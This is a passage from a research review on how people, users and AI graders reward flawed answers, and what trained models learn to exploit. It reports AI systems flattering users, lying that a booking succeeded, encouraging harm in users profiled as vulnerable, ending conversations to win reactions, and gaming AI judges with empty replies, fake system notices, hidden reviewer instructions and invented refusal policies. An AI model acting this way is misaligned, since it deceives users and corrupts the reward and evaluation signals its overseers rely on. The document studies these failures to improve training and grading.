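Park and colleagues also examined unaltered explanations from six AI models and found that omissions were the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56 to 68% of them. The policy's propensity and people's false-positive rate would therefore both be high for this kind of error, so its exposure would be too. The study covers only moral judgements, where correctness is hard to establish, so the rates may be quite different for mathematics or code.

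### Does confident wording mislead people?

Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the explanations. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The effect is modest, and confident wording did not raise participants' agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. It seems to have made them less critical without making the answer more appealing. If a developer trained a policy on agreement ratings like these, confident wording alone would raise its reward only slightly.

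People's trust in an answer may depend more on whether it hedges than on whether it sounds emphatic. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people hard trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. In all five languages studied, people relied too heavily on strongly worded answers. But people tend to rely even more on plain answers with no expression of confidence.

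*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedging an AI's answers affects whether people accept them. When researchers hedged only the wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. But this required knowing in advance which answers were wrong. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, they also hedged some correct answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in this second version were not statistically significant, but they suggest a difficulty for training. If hedges lower acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, a model that is rewarded when people accept its answers gets the most reward by never hedging.

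In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the language models did.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt. The model had been asked to rate how firmly it could defend each answer if challenged. Student volunteers, who did not see these ratings, said they would be more likely to follow the higher-rated answer in 78% of comparisons. The two answers could differ in other ways, such as how well they were argued, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording.

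Together, these studies suggest that confident wording helps some wrong answers get past people, mainly by giving people less reason to check. They provide less evidence that people reward confidence for its own sake.

### Effort, expertise and feedback

Raters may also accept a wrong answer because rejecting it means more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A developer that asks raters to explain only their rejections may similarly make approving easier than rejecting.

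Even experts can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

People can become better judges of an AI system if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered difficult questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

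These participants were taking advice, not grading answers for pay, but raters often work without such feedback too, because nobody can tell them about a mistake if nobody has established the right answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in these conversations, where the assistant was speaking directly to the person it had to convince.

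## What do users reward when they rate answers to their own questions?

People who rate answers to their own questions often want a particular answer. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly would usually rather hear that they didn't. A hired rater who reads the same exchange has no reason to prefer either answer.

Users also reveal things about themselves as they chat, and some chatbots store notes about them between conversations. A policy can therefore tailor its answer to the person who will rate it. Hired raters usually judge conversations they took no part in, so the policy has no information about them individually and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

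The claim that preference data reward sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) say the 2023 paper provides some evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but that nobody knows how much of it models pick up earlier, from their training text.

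### Do people prefer flattering answers?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the other two experiments, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply.

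Across the three experiments, participants rated the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. In the live chats, they reported 8 to 9% more trust in the approving chatbot and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Approval in the live chats also made participants feel 25% more in the right about the conflict and 10% less willing to make amends.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the results could reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval.

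In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

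In a separate experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then rated the kinds of support it gave. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Advantage of the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Validation and recognition of strengths | 0.73 |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 |
| Confidence about what to do next | 0.39 |
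| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 (not significant) |

When people could rate the advice separately, they did not rate the sycophantic chatbot's advice significantly better. A thumbs-up combines that judgement with others, such as whether the user felt comforted. Someone who came for comfort and got it can reasonably click thumbs-up, but a developer would be wrong to treat that click as evidence of good advice.

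Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people tired of constant agreement during a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. The group using a sycophantic chatbot consistently rated its conversations as more helpful than the group using a neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users are unlikely to consider this effect when they rate a chatbot's reply.

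People can recognize sycophancy when researchers ask them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings were more than two standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for less sycophantic ones. But people may not notice sycophancy when a chatbot takes their side. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair".

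Some users object to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found complaints in about 1.29% of them that sycophancy had damaged trust. These complaints came especially from people who wanted accuracy and found that ChatGPT accepted their corrections whether or not the corrections were right. Redditors who discuss the problem are hardly a typical sample, so the figure is a poor guide to how many users feel this way.

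### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged those that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

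When the conversation showed that harm had already occurred, approval was still above average if users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. Users can apparently mark down a bad answer if they discover the harm before they rate it, but those who have adopted a false belief don't know they have been harmed.

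The ratings covered whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the results don't establish that users approved because of flattery. Training also doesn't automatically reinforce what users like. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic reward model to select replies to 360 artificial prompts, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged this kind of reply.

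### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when users' approval enters training. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

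OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

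The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied on the same kind of grader as the new reward signal. If users overrate agreement, their clicks will favor it in both training and testing. Only the expert testers, who had no personal stake in the answers, raised a concern.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage until it could withdraw the update. The withdrawal took about 24 hours.

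The episode is good evidence that checks based on user approval can miss sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled comparison, also in a live product. Its researchers trained chatbots with a reward model that predicted whether users would give a message a "Love" reaction. Three versions gave this prediction no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight, and each received at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which the researchers saw as reward hacking. Perhaps people tend to react warmly to a goodbye. Policies can therefore exploit users' approval without flattering them.

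### A policy that treats vulnerable users differently

Williams and colleagues studied what a model might learn if it could tell which users were easy to exploit. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model with safety training, on conversations with simulated users in four settings. After each round, they used the best-rated conversations as examples to follow and the worst-rated ones as examples to avoid.

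| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | The user feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence | To encourage the user |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | To leave out the dangers |
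| Political questions | The user's wording hints at a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The lie about the booking, like the simulated robot's false grasp, works because people can't see what really happened. The other three settings are closer to ordinary sycophancy.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that a policy could exploit. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the therapy-like setting, since many people would value being told a hard truth. So they made only some users vulnerable and gave the policy a short profile of each user. A vulnerable user's profile might describe someone who follows suggestions without questioning them.

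Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest normally. In one test, a chef admitted to shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the policy praised his honesty and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the policy blamed his staff and family and told him his wife should be more submissive.

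Harmful encouragement earned a high score from vulnerable users and a low score from others, so the policy could score highest overall by telling the two groups apart. In further runs where half the users were vulnerable, the policy could also learn to distinguish them by subtle differences in their opening messages, although this was sometimes harder.

Ordinary tests did not detect the change. The policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. These tests average over many prompts, few if any of which would have contained the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

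### What simulated users can show about people

No person rated any answer in this experiment. Llama 3 8B, the model the policy started from, also played the users and gave the feedback in three of the settings. GPT-4o-mini gave the feedback in the fourth. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful encouragement. They also chose the 2% share, so it is not an estimate of how many real people would behave this way.

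The experiment supports the claim that if some users reward harmful answers, and the policy can recognize those users, training can teach it to target them. Williams and colleagues consider the condition plausible for at least a small minority of people. They did not test it on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

They cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, and argue that users should be easier to exploit than its paid raters. Critics later found faults in the study's reading experiment, so this evidence is weaker than it seemed at the time.

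There is better evidence that real chatbots respond to what they know about a user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then tested how five models gave personal advice with and without this background. A profile summarizing what the model knew about the user increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the background was an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so tailoring to the individual doesn't explain the whole effect. These results suggest that access to a user's history can make a model more likely to agree, but Jain and colleagues did not test whether people preferred the more agreeable advice.

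### Does sycophancy need a grader with a personal stake?

A personal stake gives people an obvious reason to reward agreement. But under the rule Shapira and colleagues derived, the reason agreeing answers score higher doesn't affect training.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people can prefer approving replies even without a real stake in the conflict. On a seven-point scale, people who discussed their own conflicts rated approving replies 0.46 points higher in quality. People who only imagined being in someone else's conflict rated them 0.64 and 0.90 points higher in the two experiments. The formats differed, so these figures don't show that a real stake weakens the preference. The people who imagined a conflict may also have adopted the other person's wish for approval. A better test would have the people who asked the questions and outside observers rate the same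 replies.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, the policy became extremely sycophantic even though its users were simulated by models that had no feelings to protect and were following instructions to respond as certain people might. Reward models and LLM judges can also favour agreement, though they have no stake in the answer.

Having a stake in a question affects which answer a rater rewards. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel may each reward a chatbot for taking their side, while an uninvolved rater who read both conversations could see the contradiction. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested for this by describing the same conflicts to chatbots from each side. DeepSeek judged the person asking blameless from both sides in 43% of conflicts in its consumer app and in 82.3% through its interface for software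 developers. In most of the study's other comparisons, the consumer app was more sycophantic than the developer interface, so tests that use only the developer interface may not reflect the answers that users see and rate.

Klem and Peters did not investigate what caused the contradictory verdicts, and user ratings may not be the cause. But a policy trained on such ratings can earn higher ones by inferring what each user wants to hear. If uninvolved raters just like praise, a policy can satisfy them by praising everyone, so inferring who the user is helps it much less.

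## Which flawed answers do AI graders accept?

AI graders make consistent mistakes, even though they don't get tired and have no stake in the questions they grade. The tests in this section involve no training, so they identify biases rather than exploits. Most concern LLM judges, though some also cover reward models.

### Answers with no content

LLM judges sometimes mark an answer as correct when it contains nothing about the question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed this when a model they were training began to reply with little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:" and kept earning rewards.

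They then tested ten such replies on five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were phrases that often open a solution, including the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge decided whether a reply matched a reference answer. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these replies.

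| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance of one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A grader that accepts few flawed answers on average can still accept a particular one often on some sets of problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems in one mathematics set but never on a set covering many subjects. General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, rejected most of the replies but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of competition problems.

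An AI grader can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still accept empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with people on the ordinary answers (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but it accepted two-thirds of the empty replies.

Seeing the question seems to be much of the reason AI graders accept flawed replies. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the prompt, leaving only the reference answer and the reply, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance on school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a grader that sees the question checks whether the reference answers it and overlooks the reply. But seeing the question can't explain every case, because removing it lowered acceptance on one set of general reasoning questions only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

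Larger judges were not reliably safer. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty replies than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

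Two judges released in 2026 differ widely in how often they accept these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B, a general model, accepted "{" on 85% of problems in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, but accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and always rejected the other 12 patterns. Newer judges can therefore largely avoid this weakness, at least for known patterns on mathematics problems.

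A judge that rejects every known pattern may still accept others. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to those they had tested and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as an answer to 16.1% of school arithmetic problems. Judges that compare two answers have a related weakness. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a study in which models that gave the same output to every prompt won surprisingly often on some benchmarks scored by LLM judges.

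### Text addressed to the judge

An LLM judge receives its instructions and the answer in the same prompt. Even if the developer marks where the answer begins, the answer can contain sentences meant for the judge. A teacher who finds "this essay deserves full marks" at the top of an essay knows that the student wrote it, but an LLM judge may treat a similar line as evidence or as an instruction.

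Several of the patterns that Lyu and colleagues tested work this way. On 90% of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, accepted an answer that claimed to be correct and promised a proof but gave none. On 61%, it accepted a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. It accepted a fake system notice demanding a positive verdict on 30%, so claims of correctness worked better on this model than a direct command. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the fake notice on only 0.6% of problems.

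A judge usually receives the words extracted from a document, so it may also read text that people cannot see on the page. In 2025, journalists found that some research papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

Other people's opinions can also sway an AI judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six judges rated the same answers on a five-point scale with and without seeing what six named people had supposedly said about the question. Seeing these comments changed the ratings, and the same comments could raise an answer's rating from one judge and lower it from another.

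Even without the opinions, these judges rated only 73.3% of answers known to be correct 4 or 5, compared with 97.5% when they also saw the benchmark's correct answer. A judge that cannot work out the answer may rely more on whatever else is in the prompt, though Guerra and colleagues did not establish that this caused the changes.

### Length, formatting and order

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges for 12 biases. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of answers in which people preferred one. The researchers then gave the worse answer an advantage unrelated to its quality.

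For seven biases, a language model added a feature, such as attractive formatting, to the worse answer and removed or weakened that feature in the better one. For the two identity biases, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. They kept only the altered pairs in which a second language model still preferred the answer that people had preferred. For the remaining three biases, they changed only the order of the answers or the surrounding text.

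The table shows how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong, as an average and range across judges.

| Bias | What changed | Average share of correct verdicts that became wrong | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Worse answer looked more attractive | 35% | 12–62% |
| Length | Worse answer was longer | 33% | 11–74% |
| Race | Better answer opened with the writer's race | 27% | 13–55% |
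| Majority opinion | Prompt said most people preferred the worse answer | 25% | 9–44% |
| Position | Worse answer came first | 25% | 8–53% |
| Concreteness | Worse answer had more figures and technical terms | 24% | 1–75% |
| Assertiveness | Worse answer sounded more confident | 23% | 6–68% |
| Sycophancy | Worse answer agreed with or flattered the user | 23% | 8–50% |
| Gender | Better answer opened with the writer's gender | 21% | 9–35% |
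| Authority | Worse answer cited more authorities | 16% | 3–63% |
| Sentiment | Worse answer had a more emotional tone | 15% | 3–51% |
| Apparent reflection | "Wait, let me think"-style text came before the worse answer | 14% | 7–34% |

The figures for majority opinion, position and apparent reflection cover only the 11 LLM judges. The other seven were reward models, which score one answer at a time rather than comparing two.

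Formatting and length had the largest effects. Zhou and colleagues also list position among the most persistent biases, but its average effect was about the same as that of majority opinion.

The sycophancy result suggests that flattery can sway AI graders as well as people. Auto-J, an older model trained to judge answers, reversed half of its correct verdicts when the worse answer agreed with or flattered the user.

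The results for race and gender are harder to interpret. A judge might mark down an answer that begins "I am a woman" because that sentence seems irrelevant or strange. A fairer test would also try an irrelevant sentence that doesn't mention identity.

### How much the judges differed

Across all the biases that applied to them, the judges reversed between 10% and 42% of their correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, had the highest. The four LLM judges trained for judging had rates of 24% or more, while the better general-purpose models had rates near 10–12%. The reward models ranged from 11% to 27%.

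Judges' accuracy on the original pairs poorly predicted their biases. Two of the reward models chose the better answer in about 83% of those pairs, but after the changes one reversed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other reversed 23%.

The measure makes the best judges look more biased than they probably are, because it counts only verdicts that went from right to wrong. After the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 384 pairs wrong that it had first got right, but it also got 291 right that it had first got wrong, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Many of its reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency. For Prometheus 7B, the numbers were 1,251 and 352, and accuracy fell by about 20 points.

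The way the researchers filtered the pairs may have the opposite effect. If the language model that checked them shared a bias with the judges, it would have rejected the pairs where that bias was strongest, and the benchmark would understate the problem.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict did well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had rates between 10% and 12%, compared with 35% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which Zhou and colleagues do not class as a reasoning model, also had a rate of 12%, so reasoning may explain only part of the improvement.

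Reasoning seems to help most with position bias. The three reasoning judges reversed 8–10% of their correct verdicts when the worse answer came first, compared with 25% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. Length remained a problem for some of them. For example, o4-mini reversed 30.5% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was longer. All the judges in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

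### A preference for their own answers

LLM judges also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high rank it gives them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the judges' preference for their own answers, which was slightly smaller when they could see which model had written each one. The preference also persisted without a rubric. A judge therefore doesn't need to be told that an answer is its own to favour it, and may prefer the kind of answer it tends to write.

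This would also explain why judges favour similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges preferred answers from their own model family or from models that behave like them. Some of this research links the preference to how predictable the judge finds the text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges on tasks with images and text, and found a preference within the family in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen models.

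Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. When a judge has answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, so it may also struggle to tell good answers from bad ones. It could then pick its own wrong answer largely by chance. To allow for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

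excess self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

As a grader on a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answers 30% of the time, which had looked like self-preference, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. One study applied this comparison to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models. For open-ended questions, it used answers that outside judges had rated inferior. On average, the comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

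Some bias remained. On open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers.

Using more capable judges does not seem to have solved the problem. On the same open-ended questions, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no excess self-preference, while the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

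The research group Epoch AI found a similar preference when it tested six recent models on tasks that its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (also 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This shows that even one of the most capable models available can be a poor judge of its own work. It doesn't show how much of the preference was specific to the model's own work, because a model that fails to recognize good human work might prefer another model's output just as strongly.

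Adding judges from other developers would not necessarily remove such errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 84 cases that one automated grader had got wrong with high confidence. The judges repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected total of about 121. The paper suggests this could happen without a shared bias if a criterion's wording points every judge clearly to one answer while the human label reflects something the wording leaves out.

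### Leniency when there are many rules

An LLM judge with a long rubric or list of rules can check an answer against every item at once or one at a time, and the two methods often give different verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, compared the two methods using 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Six judges, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed 500 conversations between users and AI systems.

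In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules. In another conversation, which Liao and colleagues describe on their project page, an AI told a slightly drunk person to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it saw that rule alone, but called the advice safe when it saw the full list.

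Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. The largest changes often involved style rules, such as being concise or warm, but all six judges also became more lenient about a safety rule against the AI pursuing goals it wasn't given.

This happened because the judges applied the individual rules more leniently, not because they lost track of their verdicts. When Liao and colleagues made the judges give a verdict on every rule before an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones. With this requirement, three judges became more consistent with the verdicts they gave when checking one rule at a time, but two became less consistent, so more structured reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem.

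The two methods also disagreed more often as the number of rules grew, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this growth is expected, because the study counts an answer as a violation if it breaks any rule. If a judge checked 57 rules separately and wrongly reported a violation in 1% of checks, at random, about 44% of flawless answers would receive at least one false report. The changes in verdicts on individual rules are better evidence of leniency, because false reports do not accumulate in that comparison.

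Even those changes don't show that the lenient verdicts were wrong, because the study has no gold standard and compares each judge only with itself. Someone who reads "be creative" on its own might fault a plain answer to a plain question, and the other rules could reasonably correct that reading. Liao and colleagues note that courts also interpret a law in light of the text around it, but they object that a judge model does so without any statement of which rules should give way.

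*UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared four LLM judges with human labels. Three were lenient, missing violations more often than they wrongly reported them. Fanar, one of the three, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false report when given no examples. ChatGPT wrongly reported violations more often than it missed them, so leniency is common among LLM judges but not universal.

A judge can also reach the right verdict without applying the rule it was given. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) deleted, replaced or negated the rule in tests of regulatory compliance, and many correct verdicts stayed the same across five models. The models did not ignore rules altogether, since they responded much more to these changes when the outcome depended on the rule. But when a judge's general sense of what is acceptable matches the rule, an accuracy test cannot show which of the two it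 used. The difference would appear only when an answer breaks the rule but looks acceptable otherwise.

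## What do models learn when an AI grader sets the reward?

An AI grader can have many biases, and a policy trained on its scores may exploit only a few of them. To see which, researchers train a policy on the grader's scores and check the policy's answers against a gold standard. The gold standard is often another AI model, and in one case the same trick worked on both.

### Full marks for refusing

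In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges that reason before scoring are better to train against than judges that score immediately. Most of their prompts were open-ended requests whose answers no program can check, so they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its judgments. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for matching its scores.

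Each judge then supplied the only reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies ended with a near-maximum score from their own judge. Gpt-oss-120b also graded their answers to 1,000 new prompts, and those results diverged. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement between a judge and gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge that set the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did gpt-oss-120b's scores keep rising? |
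|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained on scores only | 85.1 | No |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained on scores only | 86.0 | No |

Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking. The scores they got from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell, while their scores from the training judge stayed high. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b gave little warning of the hacking. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed more closely than the smaller reasoning judge, yet its policies did worse.

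The answers show that a grader that reasons can still be fooled, though these scores alone suggest that reasoning solves the problem. Liu and colleagues asked a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. It replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write text. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note that it had "correctly refused the task", and an invented policy that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about habits. Gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, reasoned that the answer contained nothing adversarial, and gave it a 9.

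The policy used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected. It probably found the strategy late, because the scores from the judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judge already had instructions to watch for answers written to win a high score and to mark them very low. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still missed it.

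The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark's 250 creative writing prompts, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, where the baseline was o3-mini. The two other starting models did not score as high on Arena-Hard.

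Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. This policy learned to answer the request, but it added requirements that the user never set and that its own answer met. It also inserted false end-of-text markers and praised itself repeatedly. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the extra requirements as the user's and mark down the other answer for missing them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

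Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of these outputs. The only human check was their own inspection, and they were looking for hacking. A person who asked for a short story would presumably reject a refusal that cites a rule against stories, but the 90% figure comes entirely from GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show how people would vote.

Imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seems to have mattered a lot. When the reasoning judges learned only from its scores, the policies trained against them went back to tricks that fooled the judge but not gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. But a judge that copies another model's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, in which case training against the judge will find answers that fool both models. This can't be the whole explanation, since the trick also fooled GPT-4.1.

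### Misread criteria and missing criteria

A rubric replaces the broad question of whether an answer is good with many narrow ones. The judge can misread a criterion and give credit that the answer hasn't earned. A better judge would fix that error, but it wouldn't fix a rubric that leaves out something important, even if it applied every criterion correctly.

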